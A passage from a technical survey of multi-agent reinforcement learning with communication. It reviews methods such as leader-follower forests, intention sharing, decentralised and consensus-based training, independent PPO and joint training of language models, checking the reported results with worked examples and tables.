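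The columns add up to 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8, so agent 1 leads. Agents 2 and 3 both depend on it most, so they become its followers. An agent that depends more on an agent outside the tree starts or joins another tree, which is why the method is called a leader-follower forest. Each agent receives the decisions of its leader, its leader's leader, and so on up the tree. Agents 2 and 3 don't receive each other's decisions, so their actions could still conflict.

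Liu and colleagues tested the forest with eight predators on a 10 by 10 grid. Two adjacent predators had to strike together to earn a reward of 10, and the team received a penalty if a predator struck alone. With a penalty of 2, the average reward for striking is positive only if the partner joins in with a probability above 1/6. As in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, untrained agents can therefore learn to avoid the action they need. A follower that strikes only after hearing that its leader will strike avoids much of this risk.

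The forest learned quickly at every penalty tested. Intention Sharing failed to solve the task, and CommNet failed once the penalty reached 1.25. The forest also had higher median win rates than the other methods in four StarCraft II battles. These results come from five training runs per method.

To test whether the learned order mattered, they compared it with a fixed line, in which agents decide one after another, and with random forests. In StarCraft, both did better than no communication, while two methods in which agents sent intentions in both directions did badly. In the hunting task with a penalty of 2.25, the fixed line learned faster at first than the learned forest and also solved the task, but its final reward was lower. Random forests gave erratic results. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from deciding in a consistent order, and less from learning the best one.

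Agents have to wait when the line is long, as they do when taking turns in MD-MADDPG. Limiting the number of levels in the forest can save time, but a low limit leaves more agents without a leader to listen to. Liu and colleagues found that coordination suffers if the limit is too low.

### Announcing, revising and announcing again

Agents can also avoid fixed leaders by revising their announcements several times before they act. *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to trading shares. Each agent has one order to complete during the day, to buy or sell a given number of shares. The buyers spend from a shared cash balance, which the sellers refill. If too many agents buy at once, the cash runs out and they may miss a good price.

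Within each time step, the agents go through $K$ rounds. In round $k$, agent $i$ combines its summary of the situation, $h_{k-1}^i$, and its last intended action, $a_{k-1}^i$, with those of the others:

$$(h_k^1, \dots, h_k^n) = C\left([h_{k-1}^1, a_{k-1}^1], \dots, [h_{k-1}^n, a_{k-1}^n]\right), \qquad a_k^i \sim D(h_k^i)$$

where $C$ is the communication network and $D$ the network that chooses actions. Only the last round's actions take effect. Intention Sharing, by contrast, delivers its messages one step late, when the chance to buy at a given price may have passed.

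During training, the agents learn from how much each round improves on the one before it. This improvement is $Q(s,a_k) - Q(s,a_{k-1})$, where $Q(s,a_k)$ is the value of carrying out round $k$'s intentions and $Q(s,a_0)$ is set to zero. The improvements add up to the value of the final actions, so each round gets credit for its own contribution. The agents never carry out the earlier intentions, so a separate network estimates the value they would have had.

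The coordination game shows why revising can work without a leader. Suppose the agents announce A and B, and each then tosses a coin to decide whether to switch. They match with probability 1/2. If they stop switching once they match, only a quarter of such conflicts remain after two revisions. An agent can still change its intended action in the last round without the others finding out, but Fang and colleagues found that intentions changed less with each round. Trading results improved sharply as the number of rounds increased to three, then levelled off.

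The experiments used stock prices from China and the United States, with six training runs per method. The table gives the average gain over the day's average price, in hundredths of a percent.

| Test period | Each order on its own | TarMAC | Intention Sharing | Repeated intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, late 2018 | 21.63 | 22.46 | 21.22 | 28.36 |
| China, late 2019 | 24.36 | 31.12 | 30.01 | 33.01 |
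| China, early 2021 | 20.01 | 21.89 | 22.04 | 25.45 |
| US, late 2018 | 4.02 | 6.54 | 5.77 | 8.11 |
| US, late 2019 | 4.39 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 7.99 |
| US, early 2021 | 4.59 | 6.99 | 5.85 | 8.23 |

TarMAC agents send encoded observations and use attention to decide which messages to heed. The version of the new method in the last column uses the same communication network and differs from TarMAC only by adding intentions and the training that goes with them. These additions improved the result in every period. In the first period, agents that handled each order separately were short of cash 40% of the time, compared with 2.6% for TarMAC agents and 1.2% for agents with repeated intentions.

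Intention Sharing did worse than TarMAC in five of the six periods. Fang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on predictions of the future, since small errors build up quickly in a noisy market. Their own agents share only what they would do now, which requires no forecast.

### Vehicles that forecast their own policies

In *IntNet*, Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) return to forecasts, this time for self-driving cars that communicate twice at each time step. Each car first sends an encoding of what it observes and its policy fingerprint from the previous step. It then sends the fingerprints it expects to have over the next $H$ steps.

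To make the forecast, a car predicts its next observation from its current one and the other cars' fingerprints, then computes what its policy would do there. It predicts the following step from its own predicted observation and the others' predicted fingerprints, so errors can build up. Sending probabilities instead of a single planned action at least lets a car show how undecided it is. A *scheduler* chooses which cars should exchange messages, and an attention network combines the messages they receive.

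The cars drove in a simulator, with their speeds, positions and destinations chosen at random. They could detect other vehicles up to 80 metres away and communicate up to 60 metres. An episode counted as a success only if every self-driving car reached its destination. The table gives success rates in percent, from 100 test episodes and three training runs per method.

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
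|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| IC3Net | 59.5 | 70.7 | 10.5 |
| CommNet | 64.1 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 | 75.4 | 66.1 |
| IntNet | 97.1 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

Lane merging, where three self-driving cars shared the road with two simulated human drivers, needed the most cooperation. IntNet's success rate there was 93.2%, compared with 66.1% for the best of the other methods. The gap is large even though both rates had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Success required all three cars to arrive, so failures were more common than they would be for a single car. If the cars arrived independently, a success rate of 10.3% would mean that each arrived 47% of the time.

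At the intersection, IntNet's lead also grew with traffic. With two cars, neither IntNet nor IC3Net had any collisions. With ten, 5.2% of IntNet's episodes and 15.4% of IC3Net's had at least one collision. Parada and colleagues did not include MAGIC, the stronger competitor, in this comparison.

In lane-merging tests with forecasts of one to six steps, success fell and became more variable beyond two steps, so two-step forecasts were used throughout. Kim and colleagues' agents could use five or seven steps, but their prey stood still and no human drivers were involved.

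It is not clear how much of IntNet's lead comes from the forecasts. Parada and colleagues tested the removal of only one part, the scheduler. Without it, the cars used every available link instead of 41% of them, and success at the intersection was about the same, at 86.3% against 88.2%. MAGIC is the closest comparison, since it also uses attention and chooses who communicates, but IntNet adds both current and predicted fingerprints. In NeurComm's tests, platoons gained a great deal from current fingerprints alone. Running IntNet with current fingerprints but no forecasts would separate the two effects, but every version tested forecast at least one step ahead.

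## Training without a common store of experience, from 2022

Most of the agents discussed so far were trained in simulators, where one program can record what every agent sees and does. Cars from rival manufacturers, or robots scattered over a large site, may have no such program. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes a way to still use MADDPG's critics in such cases. In this *concurrent training scheme*, each agent trains its own critic from its own copy of everyone's experience.

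Agents can often see each other's actions, but to build that copy they also need each other's observations. A robot can see its partner turn left, but not what the partner's camera shows unless the partner sends the picture.

The 2022 text offers the scheme for cases where storing all experience together is "forbidden". The journal version of 2024, *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, uses "not feasible" instead. This fits the scheme better, because a privacy rule that forbids one central store would hardly allow every agent to keep a full copy. The scheme makes more sense when the obstacle is technical, for example when the agents cannot all reach the same computer.

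### Two methods with a single buffer

The journal version of the survey sorts 41 methods by how they train and puts only two in this category, MD-MADDPG and Intention Sharing. But *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-driven Communication* presents MD-MADDPG with one experience buffer for all agents, and Kim and colleagues' pseudocode for Intention Sharing also uses a single buffer. Both methods would fit better in a neighbouring category of the survey, in which each agent has its own policy but a central unit collects the experience.

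These methods got their good results by training with a single buffer, and the label describes another way someone could run them. It isn't absurd, since six agents that each had a complete copy of the buffer could carry out the same critic updates as six agents sharing one.

Splitting Intention Sharing's training between agents would also be harder than the label suggests. The weights that produce an agent's messages are trained using the messages' effect on every partner's actor and critic. If the agents trained separately, each partner would have to send back how its critic's value changes with each number in the message. With five-number messages and batches of 128, as in Kim and colleagues' predator-prey tests, each partner would send 640 numbers per update. The agent and its partners would also need to use the same samples.

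### What the copies cost

Take six agents, each with 20 numbers in its observation and two in its action. At every step, each agent sends 22 numbers to five others, so the team sends

$$6 \times 5 \times 22 = 660$$

numbers. At four bytes each, this is about 2.6 kilobytes, which a modest radio link can carry many times a second. If one transmission reaches everyone, 132 numbers are enough. The cost of direct exchange grows roughly with the square of the team size, so 30 such agents would send 19,140 numbers per step. Camera images would cost far more. With pictures of 100 by 100 pixels at one byte per pixel, six agents would send 300 kilobytes per step.

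A joint transition holds 120 numbers for the observations, 120 for the next observations, 12 for the actions and one for the agent's own reward. These 253 numbers take 1,012 bytes, so a million transitions take about 1 gigabyte per agent and 6 gigabytes for the team. An agent that stores whole episodes in order can save nearly half of this space, because each next observation is also the current observation of the following step.

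MD-MADDPG needs more space because its buffer also records the 200 numbers that each agent found in memory. For six agents, this adds 1,200 numbers to every transition and brings each copy to 5.8 gigabytes. A copy of that size still fits on an ordinary computer, so storage and bandwidth are poor reasons to avoid the scheme for small teams with short observations.

### The missing next action

An agent needs more than a complete copy of the experience to train its critic. As in MADDPG, the critic's target depends on every partner's next action, $a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j')$. The copy contains the observation $o_j'$ but not the target actor $\mu_j'$, which changes throughout training.

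Agents could send each other their target actors. In Pesce and Montana's experiments, the MADDPG actors had two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. With 20 inputs and two outputs, such a network has 142,594 parameters. Or each agent could compute its own next actions for the transitions in a partner's batch and send only those actions. The table compares the traffic for six agents that update once every 100 steps with batches of 1,024, as MD-MADDPG does.

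| What the agents exchange | Numbers sent per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Observations and actions | 66,000 |
| Complete target actors | 4,277,820 |
| Next actions for the sampled transitions | 61,440 |

Sending actions instead of networks reduces communication by a factor of about 70 and keeps the networks private. The agents must know which transitions their partners have drawn, but they can arrange this with a common random seed, as Omidshafiei and colleagues' agents did. They must also wait for each other's replies before every update.

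Agents that share one set of actor weights do not need these messages, because each can apply its own target actor to a partner's observation. However, they must keep their copies of the network identical, and they no longer have the separate policies that define concurrent training. The target formula for Intention Sharing applies agent $i$'s target policy to every agent's observation, although the agents have separate actors. This is probably a notation error.

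The remaining option is for each agent to estimate the others' policies from their recorded actions, as Lowe and colleagues' agents did. This requires no further messages, but six agents need 30 estimates because each must model the other five. Intention Sharing already trains a network to predict the other agents' actions, but uses it only to write messages. The same network could also supply the missing actions for the critic, though its prediction errors would introduce errors into the critic's target.

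An agent with perfect records would still learn the wrong values if its copy of its partner's actor were out of date. In the earlier example of two robots at a heavy door, a robot whose copy predates the partner's change would keep training its critic to value the push at 8.1 instead of 1.8.

Ahilan and Dayan (2021) point out in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* that stored messages also go out of date. To refresh them, an agent would need its partners' help or a copy of their current message-writing networks.

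### Sending only the surprising experiences

Complete records may not be worth having. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024) gave each agent an independent deep Q-learner with its own replay buffer and let agents send each other their most surprising transitions. They measured surprise as the size of the Q-learning error, the gap that each update partly closes.

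In the main version, an agent compares each new transition's error with the errors of its last 1,500 transitions and sends the new one to the other agents if it ranks in the top 10%. They add it to their buffers and learn from it as if it were their own. A transition contains only the sender's observation, action, reward and next observation, so it doesn't record what the sender's partners did.

| Task | Training steps | Reward without sharing | Reward with selective sharing |
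|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 800,000 | 181.4 | 454.5 |
| Battle | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial pursuit | 300,000 | −719.8 | −506.3 |

In Pursuit, several agents must close in on a randomly moving target from different sides. In the other two tasks, one team learned while the opposing team kept a fixed, previously trained policy. Results were similar when the opponents also kept learning.

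Agents that shared every transition, which amounts to one global buffer of individual experience, did no better than agents that shared nothing, and in Pursuit they eventually did slightly worse. Sharing a small random selection did not help significantly either. In Pursuit, sharing between 1% and 10% of transitions, chosen by their error, worked best.

Sharing surprising transitions may not help when partners are learning. Suppose several pairs of agents play the coordination game, and each agent values A at 9 because its partner plays A nine times in ten. A success gives a reward of 10, an error of 1, and a failure gives 0, an error of 9. The 10% of transitions with the largest errors are then all failures. If an agent with 1,000 rounds of its own received 100 failures from each of seven others, the average reward for A in its data would be about 5.3, although the true value is 9. But if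 the partners really had begun to switch to B, the same rule would quickly spread evidence of the change. Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured reward, not the accuracy of the value estimates, so their results do not show how often either effect occurs.

The method also assumes that agents are interchangeable, meaning they have the same possible observations and actions and affect the environment in the same way. If the agents differ, as a drone and a truck do, a transition that is unexpected for one may be irrelevant to the other.

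MADDPG performed very poorly in all three tasks, despite extensive tuning. Agents with shared parameters did much worse than agents that selectively shared experiences in Pursuit, about as well in Battle, and better in adversarial pursuit. More information about the other agents therefore did not always improve learning.

### Agreeing on values with neighbours

Some agents cannot share even a few observations. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives the example of power producers that must coordinate their output but want to keep their costs private. In the paper's method, DNA-MARL, agents communicate only during training and only with their neighbours in a network, and they never share their observations.

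Each agent has its own reward, but the aim is a high average reward for the team. The actor-critic version works as follows:

1. After an episode, each agent computes a value target for every time step from its own reward and its own critic, $y_t^i = r_{t+1}^i + \gamma V_i(o_{t+1}^i)$.
2. Agents repeatedly replace their targets with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' targets for the same time step.
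3. Each agent trains its critic towards the resulting number and makes its own action more likely if that number is higher than its critic expected.
4. From time to time, neighbours also average their actor and critic weights.

Suppose three agents form a chain and only the first earned anything, so their targets for some moment are 12, 0 and 0. In each round, each end agent's new target is two-thirds of its own plus a third of the middle agent's, while the middle agent averages all three.

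| Round | First agent | Middle agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 4.79 | 4 | 3.21 |

The agents' numbers approach 4, the team's average, without any agent learning how the others obtained theirs. The last agent gets no information about the first agent's success until the second round. In Varela and colleagues' tests, the links changed at random from round to round, which slows agreement but does not prevent it if the agents continue for enough rounds.

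The table compares DNA-MARL with a central critic that receives all observations, an earlier method in which neighbours average only their critics' weights, and independent learners. It shows the best average reward for each over ten training runs. All four use the same basic actor-critic method and learn from fresh data.

| Task | Central critic | DNA-MARL | Averaged critic weights | Independent |
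|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Guarding a landmark | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
| Spreading out | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
| Catching prey | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

DNA-MARL nearly matched the central critic everywhere. The independent learners pursued their own rewards, whereas the central critic used the team's. In the prey task, only the agent that makes the catch earns a reward, so an independent learner has no reason to drive the prey towards a partner. Part of DNA-MARL's lead over the independent learners must therefore come from giving every agent the same goal, and the comparison can't separate this from any help in following the others' policies. Including independent learners trained on the team's reward would have helped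 to separate the two effects.

DNA-MARL's results were less favourable with Q-learning and replay buffers. It did better than independent Q-learning in all three foraging tasks, scoring 0.51 against 0.42 in the hard one. The two methods were level in the prey task, where DNA-MARL scored about 15.8 against 15.5, and DNA-MARL's average was slightly lower in the other two tasks.

The method is only partly private, because agents keep their observations to themselves but reveal their policies when they average their actors with their neighbours'. Averaging also works only if the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions. It makes their policies more similar, so partners are easier to predict but specialised roles are harder to learn.

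### Agreeing on how old the data is

Neighbours can use the same averaging trick to correct for old data. Foerster and colleagues' importance weights required each learner to know its partners' current policies. Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), in *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, use a method that avoids this. Each agent $k$ computes only its own ratio $\rho_k$, the probability of its action under the policy it is learning divided by the probability under the policy that generated the data. The agents then average the logarithms of these ratios with their neighbours. Once they agree, each can recover the joint weight for all $K$ agents:

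$$\rho = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k = \exp\left(K \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \rho_k\right)$$

No agent has to reveal its policy, but the formula multiplies the average by $K$, which magnifies small disagreements. With six agents, an average that is too high by 0.1 multiplies the joint weight by $e^{0.6}$, making it 82% too high. The weights also vary as widely as Foerster and colleagues' did, because they are products over all agents.

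Neighbours in this method average their critics too, and combine their beliefs about the hidden state of the environment. Zhaikhan and colleagues prove that the result comes close to what agents could achieve if they saw the true state, as long as the state changes slowly. They suggest using the method for networks of sensors or maintenance machines. Agents must also know how likely each observation is in each state, which a robot learning in an unfamiliar building would not know.

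### When everyone responds at once

If agents send nothing, they are independent learners. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023) use a small example in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* to show how independent learning can fail even when all agents have the same goal.

Three agents try to estimate a hidden number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sees $x$ plus its own random error, with variance 0.5, and multiplies what it sees by a factor $K_i$. The team's estimate is the average of the three results, and its loss is the squared error. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives each agent's best factor for given choices by the other two:

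$$K_i = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} K_j$$

The best common factor is $6/7$, or about 0.857. Suppose all three agents start at 1, which is slightly too high. Each calculates that it should drop to 0.667 to compensate for the other two. Because all three drop at once, the team's estimate becomes too low, and they all overcorrect in the other direction. Each round multiplies their distance from the best factor by $-4/3$.

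The trouble here comes from the size of the steps. If each agent moves only halfway to its best response, the same three agents settle almost at once:

| Round | Full response | Halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 1.111 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 1.309 | 0.857 |

Larger teams need smaller steps. With $n$ agents in this task, the fraction of the way that each agent moves in a step must stay below $2/(1 + (n-1)/1.5)$. The limit is 46% for six agents and just under 10% for 30. Malenfant's bound also suggests this, because the other agents' individual policy changes can add up.

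Nekoei and colleagues propose that agents take turns learning, so that while one agent finds its best response, the others keep their policies fixed. In the estimation task, each full cycle of turns cuts the distance from the best factor by almost half in the long run. They prove that taking turns works for any task with a common, bounded reward. No best response can lower the team's return, and because the return also has an upper limit, it must converge.

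The proof guarantees only that no agent can improve the result alone. In the coordination game, two agents that both play B earn 6 and keep playing B, because an agent that switches to A alone earns nothing. The proof also relies on the common reward. In matching pennies, which has no common reward, players who take turns choosing their best response never stop switching.

### Fast and slow learners

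Taking turns wastes time because, with ten agents, nine are always waiting. Nekoei and colleagues therefore let the waiting agents learn too, but at a lower rate, and pass the higher rate from agent to agent after a set number of steps. The method becomes independent learning if the two rates are equal and turn-taking if the lower rate is zero. Bowling and Veloso's rule also varied the learning rate, but based on whether a player was winning.

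They applied the idea to independent deep Q-learning and to independent PPO, a policy-gradient method, on 12 cooperative tasks with two to ten agents. The scores run from 0 for the worst method on a task to 1 for the best.

| Method | Mean, same rate | Mean, two rates | Median, same rate | Median, two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.363 | 0.404 | 0.464 | 0.507 |
| Independent PPO | 0.534 | 0.599 | 0.578 | 0.714 |

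The gains are modest, and some of them may come from tuning. With five candidate learning rates and five switching periods, a method that uses two unequal rates has 100 possible settings, while ordinary independent learning has five. The best of 100 noisy results tends to look better than the best of five. Nekoei and colleagues also ran a fairer test of Q-learning, in which each version got 50 tuning trials. The version with two rates did better on seven of ten tasks, which would happen about one time in six if neither version were better.

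Using two learning rates helped most on tasks such as hard StarCraft battles, where methods with central information had the largest lead over independent learners. This supports the idea that agents learn more easily with partners that learn more slowly. Still, two-rate PPO closed only 16% to 58% of the gap to the best central methods, depending on the group of tasks. The agents also have to agree in advance on who learns fast and when, so they are not entirely independent.

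### What independent gradient learners are sure to reach

With a common reward, there is a simple reason why independent learners can succeed without following each other's policies. Let $J(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)$ be the team's expected return. Each agent climbs the gradient of $J$ in its own parameters. Put end to end, these separate gradients are the gradient in all the parameters:

$$\nabla J = \left(\nabla_{\theta_1} J,\; \dots,\; \nabla_{\theta_N} J\right)$$

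Simultaneous learning is therefore ordinary gradient ascent on one function. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the return rises until its gradient is zero for every agent. The argument also covers *potential games*, in which agents' rewards may differ, but whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single shared function changes by exactly as much as that agent's return.

The agents need gradients that match their partners' current behaviour, which fresh data provides but a replay buffer may not. An agent that learns from fresh data can keep up with its partners without modelling them, but it has to collect new experience after every few updates. The argument also does not establish which solution the agents reach, so learners in the penalty game could still converge to the poor one.

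When agents compete, they no longer follow the gradient of one shared function, and simultaneous learners can circle. Learning at different speeds can help here too. Nekoei and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that two competing policy-gradient learners reach a min-max equilibrium if one learns much more slowly than the other. In matching pennies, let $x$ be the slow player's probability of playing heads minus one half. The fast player soon finds its best reply, which gives the slow player a payoff of $-2|x|$. The slow player in effect maximises its worst-case payoff by moving towards $x = 0$. The fast player needn't settle in this simple version, since its best reply changes whenever $x$ changes sign.

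Sayin and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 for agents that learn values instead of gradients. Each agent updates its estimates of state values more slowly than its estimates of action values, so both agents can follow the same rule. Nekoei and colleagues note that both proofs cover only two-player zero-sum games.

### Independent PPO

The most striking evidence for learning without tracking comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for single agents. PPO uses fresh data and discourages large changes of policy. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent collected the data, and let $\delta$ be the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it did than the critic expected. PPO maximises the average of

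$$\min\left(\rho\,\delta,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\delta\right)$$

where clipping replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an agent gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round of updates.

In independent PPO, each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues tested this method on 16 StarCraft battles in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020). The table compares the method's median win rates, in percent, with published results for MAPPO, the version of PPO whose critic receives the full state.

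| Battle | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 |

Two research groups produced these numbers, so differences in code and tuning could explain some of the gap. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore also gave their own agents critics that take the full state as input, and these agents did substantially worse on several hard battles. Independent PPO also beat QMIX, a leading centrally trained method, on the three hard battles in the table.

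Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six battles tested, and lowering the learning rate instead did not restore their performance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping protects against some kinds of non-stationarity, for example by suppressing disastrous updates.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If every action's probability stayed within 20% of its old value, an agent's policy would change by at most 0.1 in total variation per round. In the coordination game, a partner that starts by playing A with probability 0.9 would then need at least 11 rounds before B became the agent's better choice. An agent with fresh data each round would have plenty of warning. However, clipping only removes the incentive to exceed the 20% limit, so policies can still change faster than this. Nekoei and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Sun and colleagues that independent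 PPO steadily improves the team's return if the joint policy stays within a limited range of the old one. With more agents, each one's policy can change less within that range.

However, PPO without clipping is often unstable for a single agent as well. The StarCraft experiments did not compare the benefit of clipping when the partners learn with its benefit when their policies are fixed, so they do not show that clipping helps agents cope with each other's changing policies.

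The agents also shared one actor network and one critic network, so they were less independent than the name suggests. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts independent PPO with shared parameters as centralised training for this reason. These StarCraft results are good evidence that a critic can work without the other agents' observations and actions, but weaker evidence about robots that each train their own network from their own experience. Nekoei and colleagues' version, which gives each agent its own actor and critic, is closer to that case.

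Other comparisons of the two kinds of critic give mixed results. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that independent PPO and MAPPO typically perform about equally well, and that a central critic can do better if the relevant features are hand-picked. But in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024), MAPPO learned a winning policy faster than independent PPO on a simulated cyber-security task, and its results varied less between runs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared PPO with methods that use replay buffers and found that PPO was competitive on four sets of cooperative tasks, with little tuning.

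Agents that learn only from fresh data may struggle more in very large teams. In Mahlau and colleagues' photonics tasks, one such method performed about as well as the full-buffer critic on the design with 400 agents but much worse on the design with 27,040.

Some failures have little to do with agents keeping up with each other's changing policies. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO, like many methods with central training, can settle on a poor combination of actions when a good one fails unless every agent takes part. They suspect that this rarely hurts performance in StarCraft, because a battle lasts many steps and agents can coordinate one after another. Agents can't do this in the climbing game, where they all choose once, at the same time.

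## Language models trained together, from 2024

The agents described so far choose among a few moves or set a few numbers. Large language models (LLMs) write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers now train teams of them with similar methods, usually treating the prompt as the observation and the whole response as the action. The reward comes from a check on the result, such as running the code the models wrote.

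A common training rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25, before any such division.

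Language models trained as a team also have to cope with each other's changing policies. Suppose one model writes a helper function, another writes the main program that calls it, and both earn a reward only if the combined code passes its tests. If the first model changes the order in which the helper returns results, a main program that relied on the old order will start to fail. When the models can read each other's text, a partner's new behaviour also changes the prompts a model receives, but the model can see at least part of the change.

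### One set of weights or several

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two arrangements. In one, a single model plays every role with a different prompt for each, and the data from all roles go into one update. In the other, each role has its own model, trained only on that role's data. An update to the shared model changes every partner at once, as with parameter sharing among smaller agents.

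A shared model also needs a separate reward baseline for each role it plays. Suppose the first player in a game wins 60% of the time, with rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second player averages −0.2, so a draw is better than its usual result, but it gets no credit for one if the baseline is the overall average of 0. SPIRAL, a method described in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), trains one model to play both sides of such games and calculates advantages separately for each role. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists work in which unmodified GRPO was unstable with several agents, and normalising each agent's advantages separately restored convergence.

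Separate models take more memory. Agents can use less by sharing one fixed base model and each training their own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights.

### Debaters that learn to revise

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) used adapters that each had less than 0.2% as many parameters as the base model. Their agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers, and revise their own over several turns. A trained verifier estimates the probability that each answer is correct. An agent's reward combines the verifier's score for its current answer with the scores for later answers. In one version, these later answers include its partners'.

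All the agents update together with PPO, each with its own critic, and train on each batch of debates four times. In the later passes, they learn from answers their partners gave before their policies changed, although PPO's clipping discourages large changes.

In the main experiments, two agents trained over three turns, starting from a model with 3.4 billion parameters. Three agents then debated questions of a kind they had not trained on. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. The table gives accuracy in percent. Training covered only the second and third turns, so the first column is the same for both teams.

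| Test questions | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI | Trained on GSM8K | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

When answering alone, without a debate, the trained models scored about the same on GSM8K as the untrained model (60.4% and 61.1%, against 60.9%). Park and colleagues also trained a model to copy the best tenth of 12,800 debates, but its accuracy fell to 57.8% in the second turn and 52.5% in the third.

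So the agents learned something about debating, but not necessarily about adapting to partners that were also learning. The prompt for each revision shows the verifier's score for every answer, and the verifier judged 91% of GSM8K answers correctly. An agent could improve a great deal by learning to trust the highest-scoring answer, which it could learn from partners that never changed.

### Would a frozen partner do as well?

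Park and colleagues compare joint training to training with a fixed partner, but only in a small game without language models. In each turn, two players each choose to collaborate or work independently. Collaborating earns less in the first turn, for example 0.3 instead of 0.5, but if both players collaborate then, each earns 1 in the second turn. Otherwise, the most they can earn in the second turn is 0.5, by working independently.

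If a fixed partner collaborates with probability $\pi$, collaborating in the first turn is worth

$$0.3 + \pi + 0.5(1-\pi) = 0.8 + 0.5\pi$$

in total, and working independently is worth 1. Collaboration pays only if $\pi$ is at least 0.4, so an agent that trains with a less cooperative partner learns to work alone. Two agents that both optimise, with a very small bonus for randomness, end up collaborating if

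$$R_{\text{both}} > 3R_{\text{alone}} - 2R_{\text{collab}}$$

where $R_{\text{both}}$ is the reward of 1, $R_{\text{alone}}$ is 0.5 and $R_{\text{collab}}$ is 0.3. The right-hand side is 0.9, so they collaborate.

However, this is also the condition for collaborating with a frozen partner that collaborates exactly half the time. In the two-turn game, joint training therefore has an advantage only over training with frozen partners that collaborate less often than that. With a frozen partner that collaborates more often, collaboration is the better choice in more cases than under joint training.

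In games of 10 and 20 turns, the jointly optimised players collaborated more in the first turn than a player whose fixed partner collaborated with probability 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. Park and colleagues calculated these policies by working backwards from the last turn, so the result describes the policies two rational players would adopt, not whether learners would reach them. None of their language-model experiments trains one model with frozen partners.

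### One score for the whole team

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended GRPO to separate models that share a reward. In their method, MAGRPO, the models write $G$ joint responses to a task. Joint response $g$ has the return $R^{(g)}$, and every model's update uses the same advantage:

$$\hat A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)}, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \frac1G \sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat A^{(g)}\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i\left(a_i^{(g)} \mid h_i^{(g)}\right)$$

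Here $h_i$ is what model $i$ has read and written so far. The models update together after each episode and then discard the data. If an episode has several turns, they update once per turn, starting with the last, so the data for the first turn are slightly old when the models use them.

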